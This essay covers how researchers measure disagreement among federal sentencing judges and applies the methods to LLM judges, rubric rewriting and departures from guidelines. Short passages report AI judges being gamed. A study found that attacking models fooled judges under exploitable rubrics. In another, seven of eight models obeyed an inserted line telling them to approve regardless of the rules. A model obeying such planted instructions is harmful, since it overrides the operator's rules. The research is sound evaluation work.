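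The method fails if the assignment isn't random. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested this by checking whether judges in the same office received similar shares of drug, fraud and violent cases. Their test excluded 23 offices, including all four where clerks had described non-random assignment. This left 77,201 cases from 26 offices, about a quarter of all federal criminal cases between July 1981 and December 1993. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because courts assign cases before anyone knows which will end in conviction. If they had kept only the convictions, a judge who dismissed weak cases would have seemed to receive a more serious caseload.

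### Why averages understate disagreement

Random assignment makes caseloads comparable, but not individual cases. Researchers can therefore compare judges' averages, which measure only the level part of their disagreement. Suppose two judges receive equal numbers of frauds and robberies:

| Judge | Fraud | Robbery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Y | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

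Two judges' average sentences can be identical even when every defendant's sentence would differ by two years depending on the judge. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) calls the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg". It cites the economist Joel Waldfogel's analysis of cases in northern California, in which judges' overall harshness explained 2.3 percent of the variation in sentences and their differing reactions to particular kinds of case explained another 9 percent.

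Hofer and colleagues found something similar in 41 cities before the guidelines. Differences in judges' overall harshness accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance, and their differing treatment of seven broad types of offence accounted for 6.0 percent. Chance contributes to both figures, and more to the second because each judge hears fewer cases of any one type. But two judges who disagree about which frauds are serious could have the same average sentence for fraud, so the two figures together leave out some pattern differences.

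These percentages are small partly because sentences in real cases range from probation to life in prison, and most of that variation comes from differences between the cases. A judge effect of 2.4 percent still amounted to a standard deviation of about 9 months.

### Separating harsh judges from chance

Even judges who sentenced identically would have different averages, because some would happen to receive more serious cases. To measure this effect, Anderson and colleagues randomly redistributed the 1986 and 1987 sentences among the judges. The gap between two judges in the same office still averaged 24.4 percent of the office's average sentence, compared with 30.8 percent in the actual records. A study that only compared averages would therefore have greatly exaggerated the disparity.

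The researchers used a random-effect model to remove the part of the differences between judges that was due to chance. In this model, each judge has an underlying average sentence for the office's mix of cases, which can't be observed directly. Individual sentences vary around that average, with many zeros and a few very long terms. The researchers estimated how widely the judges' underlying averages spread around the office's average by finding the spread that makes the recorded sentences most probable. If a judge's recorded average is far from the office's but is based on only 30 cases, the model attributes more of the difference to chance than it would with 300 cases.

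A simple calculation gives an answer close to the model's estimate of 17 percent. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the real gap should be roughly √(30.8² − 24.4²), or 19 percent. With an average sentence of 29 months, the model's estimate means that two typical judges in the same office differed by 4.9 months before the guidelines.

This disparity is smaller than the one in the 1979 survey of invented cases. A gap of 17 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percent of the average sentence, compared with 39 percent in the survey. The survey included judges from all over the country, but the comparison from court records is only between judges in the same office, so it leaves out regional differences.

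From 1988 to 1993, after the guidelines took effect, the estimated gap was 11 percent, or 3.9 months, while the average sentence had risen to about 35 months. The 95 percent interval for the drop in the gap is about 2 to 10 percentage points. When the researchers followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1988–89, the gap fell more, from 18 to 8 percent. But when they left out 1988 as a transition year, it fell only from 17 to 13 percent, which could be due to chance.

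Random assignment shows how much judges differed in each period, but not why the difference changed. Courts still applied the old rules to roughly half of the cases that began in 1988 and 1989, because the crimes predated the guidelines or constitutional challenges to the guidelines were still pending. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially to the fall in disparity. Drug cases also became more common, but adjusting for the mix of offences gave much the same result. No comparable group of federal courts went without the guidelines, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the mandatory minimums.

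### A fall in percentages but not in months

Hofer and colleagues studied the same reform by comparing sentences from 1984–85 with those from 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. They measured harshness by its share of the total variance and also converted that share to months:

| Judges compared | Measure | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 42 judges, nine cities | Share of variance | 2.32% | 1.24% |
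| | Standard deviation | 7.9 months | 7.6 months |
| All active judges, 41 cities | Share of variance | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| | Standard deviation | 8.9 months | 9.7 months |

In the nine cities, the judges' share of the variance fell by almost half, but the difference between judges in months hardly changed. The total variance must therefore have grown by about 75 percent. If it had stayed the same, the judges' share would have fallen only from 2.32 to about 2.17 percent. Most of the apparent improvement came from sentences varying more for other reasons, such as the type of crime, and not from judges moving closer together.

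The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In a study of three districts, Waldfogel measured the average distance between each judge's mean sentence and the court's mean. Between 1984–87 and 1988–90, it rose from 4.2 to 9.9 months in New Haven and from 5.8 to 10.4 months in Manhattan, and barely changed in San Francisco. Hofer and colleagues analysed the same three places with their own data. They also found no improvement by Waldfogel's measure, but the share of variance in sentences attributable to judges fell in all three.

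A relative measure helps show whether judges have become more consistent while all sentences are getting longer. But a defendant serves the sentence in months, so the absolute gap matters more to him. Dividing by the average sentence, as Anderson and colleagues did, is safer than dividing by the total variance, which can grow just because Congress punishes one crime much more harshly than another. Their estimate fell both as a percentage and in months, so it is the better evidence that the reform worked.

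The effect also varied by offence. Hofer and colleagues found that differences between judges accounted for less of the variance in drug sentences under the guidelines (4.6 percent, down from 7.5), but more in immigration sentences (10.4 percent, up from 5.9) and slightly more in robbery sentences.

### Did the guidelines move discretion to prosecutors?

Critics argue that the guidelines moved disparity to an earlier stage. Under the old system, a judge who thought a prosecutor had charged someone too harshly could give a shorter sentence, and parole officials could later even out some differences in time served. Binding guidelines tied the sentence to the charge and the facts, so decisions about those had more influence. In a drug case, for example, an undercover agent could raise the sentencing range by asking to buy a larger amount.

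Prosecutors also controlled the main way to get a sentence below the guideline range, a reduction for helping to convict someone else, because a judge could grant it only if the prosecutor asked. Anderson and colleagues report that 8.5 percent of defendants in Connecticut received this reduction in 1994, compared with 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. Differences in how much defendants helped seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

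Plea bargains gave prosecutors further influence. Hofer and colleagues cite research by Stephen Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel, who found that lawyers got around the guidelines in 20 to 35 percent of cases, most often those involving drugs or weapons. The Sentencing Commission's evaluation found that plea agreements brought 14 percent of guilty-plea cases below the original range, by an average of 40 months. In a later survey, three-quarters of federal trial judges said prosecutors had the most influence on the final guideline sentence.

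This evidence shows that prosecutors had a great deal of power under the guidelines, but not how much more disparity they caused than before. Prosecutors also chose charges and made bargains under the old system, and there is no equally good measure of how inconsistent they were then. Comparing judges can't provide one, because randomly assigning cases to judges spreads each prosecutor's habits across all the judges. A direct test would need cases to be randomly assigned to prosecutors.

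Studies that compare defendants with the same guideline range also miss disparities that arise before sentencing. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) points out that the range itself depends on charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. If a prosecutor charges one of two similar offenders more severely, their ranges differ, and adjusting for the range treats the resulting gap in their sentences as justified.

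The Sentencing Commission's early evidence that the guidelines worked had a similar weakness. In 1991 it compared offenders matched on the facts that the guidelines treat as relevant. Among unarmed bank robbers with previous convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences shrank from 138 months to 26. Anderson and colleagues object that this only confirms that judges followed the guidelines. Judges in the 1980s may have given weight to facts that the Commission later excluded, and the Commission counted any resulting differences in sentences as disparity.

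The old parole system also complicates the comparison. Parole officials had their own guidelines, which reduced differences in time served between prisoners whom judges had given unequal terms. When the Commission compared the time offenders could expect to serve, the spread fell by a statistically significant amount in only three of its eight matched groups. The reform therefore made announced sentences more consistent, but its effect on time in prison was less certain.

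Some critics argued that the guidelines had increased disparity. Judge Gerald Heaney compared offenders sentenced in 1989 under the old and new rules and found a wider racial gap under the new ones. But the old rules applied only to crimes committed before November 1987, so the old-rule cases he studied had taken more than a year to reach sentencing. Hofer and colleagues note that the guideline group therefore contained more of the cases that courts handle quickly, such as drug trafficking, which carried long sentences and more often involved Black defendants.

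In the 41 cities, the share of variance in sentences linked to the city rose from 1.8 percent before the guidelines to 5.6 percent after, mainly because of drug cases. Defendants aren't assigned to cities at random, so the increase could reflect different crimes as well as different local practices.

### After the guidelines became advisory

In 2005, *Booker* gave judges back much of their discretion, which made it possible to study the reform in reverse. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and concluded that disparities between judges had doubled. The figures in the table come from an earlier draft, Yang's *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2013), which used 270,334 cases from courthouses that passed a test of random assignment.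 They are standard deviations between judges in the same courthouse, after removing chance variation:

| Period | Sentence length | Length, without mandatory-minimum cases | Rate of judge-initiated sentences below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
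| December 2007 to September 2009 | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

The guidelines were binding in the first two periods, and in the second, Congress had told appeal courts to review departures more strictly. The third period began with *Booker*. The fourth followed two Supreme Court decisions that made appeal courts defer more to sentencing judges and let those judges depart from the guidelines based on disagreement with the Commission's policies.

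The disparity in sentence length doubled between the first and last periods, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. From the second period to the last, it rose by a third, and the 95 percent intervals overlap (3.1 to 5.1 months and 4.5 to 6.2 months). Without the mandatory-minimum cases, the disparity was almost the same in those two periods. Sentence length alone is therefore weak evidence that *Booker* caused the doubling.

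The last column is more convincing. When appeal courts were strictest, judges differed least in how often they sentenced below the range. By the last period they differed more than twice as much, as one would expect if binding rules and strict review had held back real differences of opinion. Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had sentenced under the binding version. If so, disparity could keep growing as those colleagues retire, although it might level off once they have all left.

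These estimates may also miss some disparity, because Yang adjusted for each defendant's final offence level, which depends on how the judge settles disputed facts. If one judge regularly finds larger drug quantities than another, the adjustment removes part of the difference between their sentences.

Yang also found evidence that prosecutors respond to which judge is assigned. The share of cases with mandatory minimums varied across judges by more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points in the first period and 3.5 in the last. Because cases were randomly assigned, the judges' shares would have been about the same if prosecutors had decided on mandatory minimums without regard to the judge. Prosecutors can add a charge after learning who the judge is, and some may do so to limit a lenient judge's choices.

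Prosecutors' charging decisions complicate the meaning of a "judge effect". A lenient judge may look less lenient than she is because prosecutors bring more charges that carry mandatory minimums in her courtroom. Leaving out these cases does not fully solve the problem, because prosecutors may have chosen those charges after cases were randomly assigned to judges, and the remaining caseloads would then not be strictly comparable.

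### Differences within courthouses since Booker

Later studies still found wide gaps. U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within 30 cities from fiscal 2005 to 2017. Differences between the judges grew in 25 of the cities after *Booker*, according to Criminal Legal News' *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent*. Fiscal 2005 began about three months before the decision, so these data mainly show how disparity developed under advisory guidelines.

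*Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, covered more than 370,000 cases from 2007 to 2011 and reported large differences in sentencing within many federal districts. TRAC's newer study, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, covers 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. TRAC calculated the median prison sentence for each judge with at least 50 defendants. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. They were equal in seven courthouses and more than 60 months apart in five.

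| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 months | 64 months |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 months | 45 months |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 months | 30 months |
| Miami | 12 | 21 months | 37 months |

These gaps are not comparable with the 17 percent before the guidelines, because they measure the distance between the two most extreme judges, which tends to be larger in bigger courthouses, and they include chance variation. Suppose every judge were equally harsh, but each judge's median had a chance error of 4 months. The expected gap would be 4.5 months between two judges and about 15 months between the extremes of 23. Philadelphia's 64-month gap is far beyond that, while Miami's 16-month gap might not be. TRAC also warns that some courts don't assign every case at random, so each large gap has to be checked against the judges' caseloads.

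Medians keep a few extremely long sentences from distorting the comparison, but two judges with the same median can still treat the most serious cases very differently.

### How predictable a judge's harshness is

A difference in judges' averages matters more if it persists. Anderson and colleagues estimated that judges' harshness in one two-year period before the guidelines correlated at 0.70 to 0.75 with their harshness two years later. Earlier harshness would therefore have explained about half of the variation in later harshness. The correlations were generally lower under the guidelines, but by then the differences between judges were too small to estimate the correlations reliably.

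Defendants who know which judges are lenient have a reason to seek them out, which random assignment is meant to prevent. Prosecutors who know how harsh a judge is have a reason to adjust their charges once the case is assigned. However, even when a judge's harshness is stable, an individual sentence is not easy to predict, because the facts of the case matter far more than the judge's average.

### Random routing among LLM judges

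A platform that uses several LLM judges could run the same kind of study on its own traffic. It would send each incoming item to one judge at random, record the penalty it chooses, and compare the judges' average penalties after a few weeks. This would measure the penalties users actually receive, which an experiment with invented cases can't do.

As in the court studies, the platform should first check that each judge received a similar mix of items, using features recorded before scoring, such as language and length. It should also keep every item in the comparison. If a model refuses an item and the system passes it to a second model, the result should still count under the first, just as an acquittal counts as a sentence of zero. Otherwise a judge that refuses the most disturbing items would seem to have had an easier caseload.

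A user whose message is blocked could change a word and resubmit it until it reached a lenient judge. Assigning each user to one judge for the whole study would prevent this, but the study would then compare users rather than messages, so it would need more data.

The study would also have to be large enough to detect differences between judges. Suppose one judge blocks 5 percent of messages and another blocks 6 percent. If every message comes from a different user, the study would need about 8,200 messages per judge to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. That is a small number for a large platform, and random routing needs no extra model calls because some judge has to score each message anyway.

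Having both judges score the same messages is more efficient than routing messages between them at random. If only the stricter judge would block 1.5 percent of the messages and only the more lenient judge would block another 0.5 percent, scoring about 1,600 messages twice would be enough to detect the same one-point difference. Double scoring would also show which messages the judges disagree about. Random routing could miss a judge that is too harsh on advice and too lenient on threats, because the two errors could cancel out in its average, as with the fraud and robbery sentences.

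Random routing has an advantage when people or other software react to the judge. Human reviewers might overturn one model's blocks more often because its explanations are unconvincing, or users might learn to phrase requests in ways that one model accepts. A second score with no consequences cannot reveal these reactions. A platform could therefore route all its traffic at random and have a second judge score a small random sample, to measure both the penalties in use and the pattern differences behind them.

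Repeating the comparison each month would also show whether each judge's harshness is stable. A human judge's harshness may drift with experience, but a fixed model with fixed instructions should stay about as harsh on similar traffic. If only one model's average suddenly changes, the provider may have changed the model, or users may have found a way to evade it.

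## Written guidelines for language model judges, and departures from them

Federal judges' average sentences moved closer together after binding guidelines took effect, although mandatory minimums may have caused part of the change. Rubrics play a similar role for LLM judges, and they can be rewritten quickly. If judges disagree because a rule is unclear, a clearer rule should bring their scores closer together. But if the rule is already clear and they don't follow it, rewriting it will help little, and it is more useful to measure how often and how far they depart from it.

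### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rules make models agree. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored three collections that people had already scored: news summaries (SummEval), answers to medical questions (HealthBench) and replies in casual conversation (USR). The procedure had four steps:

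1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria already served as clauses.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material and gave short reasons.
3. The editor rewrote the clauses on which pairs of judges most often differed, after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons. It rewrote at most five clauses for each quality being scored, and never more than half.
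4. The judges scored the rest of the material with the old and new rubrics.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement. The researchers therefore made a control rubric, in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from those it had not selected for rewriting, whether or not judges disagreed about them. They made 129,770 requests in all. The table shows how scores under the new rubric compared with scores under the original:

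| Collection | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | 95% interval | Change in agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | 0.046 to 0.092 | −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.021 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.031 to 0.007 | −0.023 | −0.043 to −0.003 |
| USR | +0.027 | 0.007 to 0.047 | +0.005 | −0.011 to 0.023 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the rise on SummEval met this standard. Rewriting the disputed clauses there raised alpha by 0.074 more than rewriting the control clauses did, so the choice of clauses mattered. The drop in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine main comparisons.

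The HealthBench result is weak evidence that clarification fails, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15 percent of the items. Alpha on those items would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise overall alpha by 0.05.

The SummEval result is more troubling, since the judges moved closer to each other but no closer to the experts. To see how this can happen, suppose a rubric asks for "the harm the agent caused". Three judges count only actual damage, and two also count the risk of damage. An editor can settle the question either way, and all five will then agree. But if the people who set the standard had risk in mind, adopting the majority's reading makes the two correct judges incorrect, which increases bias even though variance falls.

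An editor model can't determine from the judges' answers alone which reading people intended. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Their editor also came from the same model family as three of the judges, which may have favoured wording that those three interpret the same way.

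With clearer guideline clauses, Flash-Lite became more consistent on SummEval but Opus 5.5 became less so. The share of repeated runs in which the judge changed its score fell from 10.2 to 5.1 percent for Flash-Lite and rose from 8.6 to 11.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

Some errors have little to do with understanding the rule. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Haiku 4.5 judged an answer consisting only of follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, but returned the value for a pass. Wording criteria so that "true" always means the feature being judged is present might prevent this.

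### When the people read the new rule too

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found more encouraging results in essay scoring and instruction following. Representative examples and added context raised agreement between people and models, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. In this study, the people and the models both worked from the modified rubrics, so a new rule could lead both to the same reading. Han and Kim compared new model scores with human scores given earlier under the original instructions, so a new rule could not change the human scores.

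He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed two remedies from law. One is to revise ambiguous rules, as an agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a broad statute. The other is to leave the rule alone and tell the judge how to interpret it, much as courts use established principles for reading statutes. They tried both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured how much a panel of models disagreed about whether a rule had been broken. Their measure was entropy, which for two possible verdicts is

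−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the panel that gives one of the verdicts. It is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0 for a unanimous panel. Both remedies reduced it significantly. Lower entropy means more consensus, however, and the SummEval experiment is a good reason not to assume that the panel also moved closer to what people would decide.

### Scored examples

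A scored example could in principle do more than a longer rule. In the invented damages case, one reference case with an agreed value would have brought the three jurors' awards into line. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried this with a benchmark in which the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and succeeds if the best answer gets the highest score. They compared it with adding a single sentence about what matters for that kind of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. These are GPT-5.4's success rates:

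| Prompt | One call per answer | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a low-quality scored example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The example helped slightly on a single call and hardly at all after averaging, which suggests that it mainly reduced chance variation. The criterion still helped after averaging.

This test probably understates the value of examples for penalties. If an example made the judge one point harsher on all four answers, the same answer would still win, so the benchmark can't detect a change in overall harshness. The example's score also came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it provided no outside standard. A better test for disparity would give several models the same example, with a score people had agreed on, and check whether the models' average scores moved closer together.

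### Agreement and resistance to gaming

A rubric can produce high agreement and still be easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's chatbot that invents a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days. A judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may score this answer highly because it is fluent.

One study audited rubrics from six automatic methods, including its own, on four properties: whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges agree when using them, whether the scores match people's preferences, and how well the rubric resists exploitation. To test the last property, an attacking model read a criterion and wrote an answer meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. If the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10, another model, which was not shown the score, decided whether the answer was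 a genuine exploit. The fool rate is the share of attacks that passed both steps.

| Source of rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Fool rate | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

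Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement of the six rubrics, but it was the hardest to exploit and predicted preferences best. Choosing a rubric by agreement alone would have ruled it out first. The fool rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7 percent of the exploits that the checking model flagged.

Roy and colleagues then repaired their own rubrics in two ways, both of which lowered agreement. Keeping only criteria that favoured the answers people preferred raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent and lowered alpha from 0.53 to 0.50. Adding safeguards, such as a maximum score for answers with a certain fault, cut the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 percent and lowered alpha by only 0.01. When they stopped trying to preserve agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9 percent and alpha to 0.49. If the rubric decides penalties, it is reasonable to accept a small loss of agreement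 in return for a lower fool rate, because people who face a penalty have a strong reason to look for loopholes.

### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

It would help to know which rules will cause disputes before anyone uses them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to specific cases. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who thinks the rule permits the case gets a value of 1, and one who thinks the rule prohibits it gets 0. A rater who answers no to both questions, because the rule doesn't seem to cover the case, gets 0.5. If m is the average of these values, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is

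4m(1 − m)

This ranges from 0, when all raters give the same definite answer, to 1. The rule's overall score is the average across cases.

Suppose two of four raters think a rule permits an action and the other two think it doesn't cover the action. Then m and the ambiguity are both 0.75. The formula splits the ambiguity into 0.5 from raters who individually can't tell what the rule requires and 0.25 from differences between raters. The larger part suggests that the rule has a gap, which the drafter should fill. If two raters had said "permits" and two "prohibits", all of the ambiguity would have come from competing readings.

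Dong and colleagues checked a version with simulated raters against 20 university speech policies, which Americans had applied to real campus controversies, with 30 raters for each policy. The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, which is only moderate but much better than asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity. On a second set of policies, built to separate decisive wording from actual agreement, direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order, so a developer who asks a model whether a rule is clear may get a misleading answer.

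Operators of LLM judges can use the judges themselves as raters, so they don't need simulated people to predict disagreement among the judges. Scores depend on the chosen cases and raters, so they are useful for comparing two drafts of a rule on the same cases but not for comparing rules across studies.

### How courts record departures

Most rubrics describe a scale without stating which score a given set of facts requires, so nobody can tell whether a low score breaks the rule. Sentencing guidelines prescribe a range, which makes obedience measurable. A researcher takes the facts that the court found, computes the range and records four things about each sentence:

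- The rate is the share of sentences outside the range.
- The direction is whether a sentence is above or below it.
- The size is the distance from the nearest end of the range.
- The stated reasons are those the judge gives for leaving the range, which federal judges must put in writing.

If the range is 33 to 41 months, a sentence of 24 months is a downward departure of 9 months, or 27 percent of the minimum. All four records are necessary because two judges who both depart in 30 percent of cases might depart in opposite directions, and a judge who rarely departs might halve the sentence each time they do.

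A low rate of departure also doesn't guarantee consistent sentences. Two judges who both stay within a range of 87 to 108 months can still give sentences 21 months apart. A judge can also lower the range by finding a smaller drug quantity, and then give a shorter sentence without recording a departure.

### Four sources of a difference in sentence

With model judges, an experimenter controls the file and can ask for every intermediate step, which makes it possible to separate these causes. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, work through a real federal case that can serve as an example. It involved a credit card fraud whose proceeds paid for a marijuana business. The two offences have these levels:

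| Step | Fraud | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 7 | 24 |
| Amount of money lost | +16 | |
| Number of victims | +2 | |
| Sophisticated methods | +2 | |
| Premises used for drugs | | +2 |
| Managing role | +3 | +3 |
| Subtotal | 30 | 29 |

The guidelines take the higher subtotal, 30, and add two levels because the second offence is almost as serious. They then subtract three because the defendant accepted responsibility, for a total of 29. A first offender at level 29 faces 87 to 108 months. (A further conviction for identity theft stays outside this calculation.)

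Now suppose that two model judges read the file. Judge A calculates the range correctly and chooses 108 months. Judge B chooses 39. B's written answers reveal four differences, which the table introduces one at a time:

| Step from A to B | Range in months | Sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's sentence | 87 to 108 | 108 | |
| B finds that the defendant did not manage anyone | 63 to 78 | 78 | −30 |
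| B forgets to add two levels for the second offence | 51 to 63 | 63 | −15 |
| B chooses the bottom of the range, not the top | 51 to 63 | 51 | −12 |
| B goes below the range because the defendant is ill | 51 to 63 | 39 | −12 |

The changes add up to the full gap of 69 months. If A's reading of the facts is right, an analyst who saw only B's final sentence would record a departure of 48 months from the correct range, but B deliberately departed by only 12. The rest came from a different reading of the file and an arithmetic mistake, and telling B to follow the guidelines more strictly wouldn't correct either.

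The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. In a different order, for instance, moving from the top to the bottom of A's original range would account for 21 months instead of 12. A study should therefore fix the order in advance or average over all orders.

The prompt must ask the model for its findings of fact, the offence level, the range, the sentence and any reason for departing. A program can then recompute the range from the model's findings. A mismatch between the recomputed and stated ranges is a calculation error, and a sentence outside the model's stated range is a deliberate departure. The experimenter can also remove causes of disparity one by one, first by supplying agreed facts and then by supplying the range.

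The reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. The models that gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences never mentioned sexual orientation. Removing the illness from B's file and running the case again would show whether the illness accounted for the 12 months. The finding of fact needs a similar check, because a judge inclined to leniency may reach a lower range by finding that the defendant managed nobody. Asking for the findings in a separate session, with no mention of sentencing, would help detect this.

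The same method works for harm ratings if the rubric prescribes scores for given facts. If a rubric required a score of 6 to 8 for unauthorised changes to live data, Sonnet 4.6's rating of 2 for the production run in Apollo's test would be a downward departure, with stated reasons, of four points from the bottom of the range. The operator could then accept those reasons or prohibit them.

### How well models calculate offence levels

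Soni and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the facts of 200 federal cases from 2021 to 2025 and asked for the offence level. A typical case had about 65 separate facts. The model could consult the statutes and the guidelines manual in one of four ways:

| Method | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One search of the manuals | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Repeated searches | 11% | 2.80 levels |
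| Tools for browsing the manuals | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Several specialised agents in sequence | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

An error of three levels matters a good deal. A first offender faces 37 to 46 months at level 21, the median in this collection, and 51 to 63 months at level 24, so the two ranges don't overlap. An error of one level is less serious because neighbouring ranges do overlap, and the final sentence may still be lawful under the correct range.

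The researchers examined 25 of the browsing method's wrong answers. In 16, the model started from the wrong guideline or combined the offences without checking the whole calculation. In five it missed a required step, such as a mandatory reduction, and in four it stopped too early. The sequence of agents returned nothing in 35 cases because the provider's content filter reacted to the text of the criminal statutes.

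Some of the wrong answers may be defensible. The reference level was usually the one prosecutors had proposed before sentencing, not the one the court adopted, although human reviewers checked that the documents supported it. GPT-5 is also well behind the best current models, which may do much better. But unless researchers check the calculation, they can easily mistake this kind of error for disobedience. Where the facts are settled, an ordinary program can do the arithmetic, so that the model only has to choose the sentence.

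### Emotional stories against stated rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether sympathetic stories lead eight models to depart from rules in nine decisions about loans, emergency treatment and grade appeals. In one scenario, a bank requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse the loan. One version adds a vivid account of hardship and danger. Another adds a passage of the same length about a botanical garden. A third raises the credit score to 700, which should reverse the decision.

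Across 14,618 answers, emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The models responded correctly to changed evidence 82 percent of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring the file. Most of the incorrect responses came from two grade appeals with debatable documents.

The main prompts included an instruction to ignore the story, which makes the result less surprising. The researchers therefore removed that instruction, deleted the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The change was then +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. But every version kept the decision rules, such as the minimum credit score, so the experiment can't show how the models would behave without guidelines.

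These rules also left little room for judgment, since a score of 672 is clearly below 680. In a separate grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval, from −1.5 to +17.9, is too wide for a firm conclusion, but a story would be most likely to have an effect in a case like this, where the rule is open to interpretation. Sentencing ranges also leave room for judgment. A model that never goes below 87 months for a sympathetic defendant might still choose 87 instead of 108.

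Chun and Elkins estimate that the effect is about a hundred times smaller than comparable effects in people. The estimate is rough because it relies on older experiments with different cases, but it fits Posner and Saran's finding that sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal.

Although the models resisted stories, seven of the eight complied when the researchers inserted a line telling them to approve regardless of the rules, and approvals rose by 51 points. An operator who worries about departures from the guidelines should therefore be at least as concerned about instructions hidden in the material as about emotional appeals.

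### Comparing no guideline, an advisory one and a binding one

The court reforms suggest a direct experiment. Several models would sentence the same defendants repeatedly under different instructions:

| Condition | What the model receives besides the case file |
|---|---|
| No guideline | The statutory maximum |
| Advisory | The maximum, the correct range, and permission to depart with reasons |
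| Binding | The maximum, the correct range, and an order to stay inside it |
| Advisory, shifted | As in the advisory condition, but with a range several levels too high or too low |

Supplying the range prevents calculation errors from obscuring the effect of the instructions. But the range also anchors the models' judgments, which is why the shifted condition is necessary. If models follow a wrong range as closely as a correct one, even when the file contains everything they need to notice the mistake, their agreement in the advisory condition may come more from the numbers than from the guideline's reasoning.

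Some of the improvement in consistency under a binding guideline is automatic. If every sentence falls between 87 and 108 months, the standard deviation can't exceed 10.5 months, however the judges assess the case. A fair benchmark is the set of sentences from the no-guideline condition, with any outside the range moved to its nearest end. If the sentences in the binding condition vary just as much as these adjusted ones, the guideline has reduced variation only by cutting off the extremes.

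*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a statistical model, not a language model, that follows the steps of Chinese sentencing law and limits its output to the statutory range. Since the model can't depart from that range, it is more useful to record how often the limit changes its answer.

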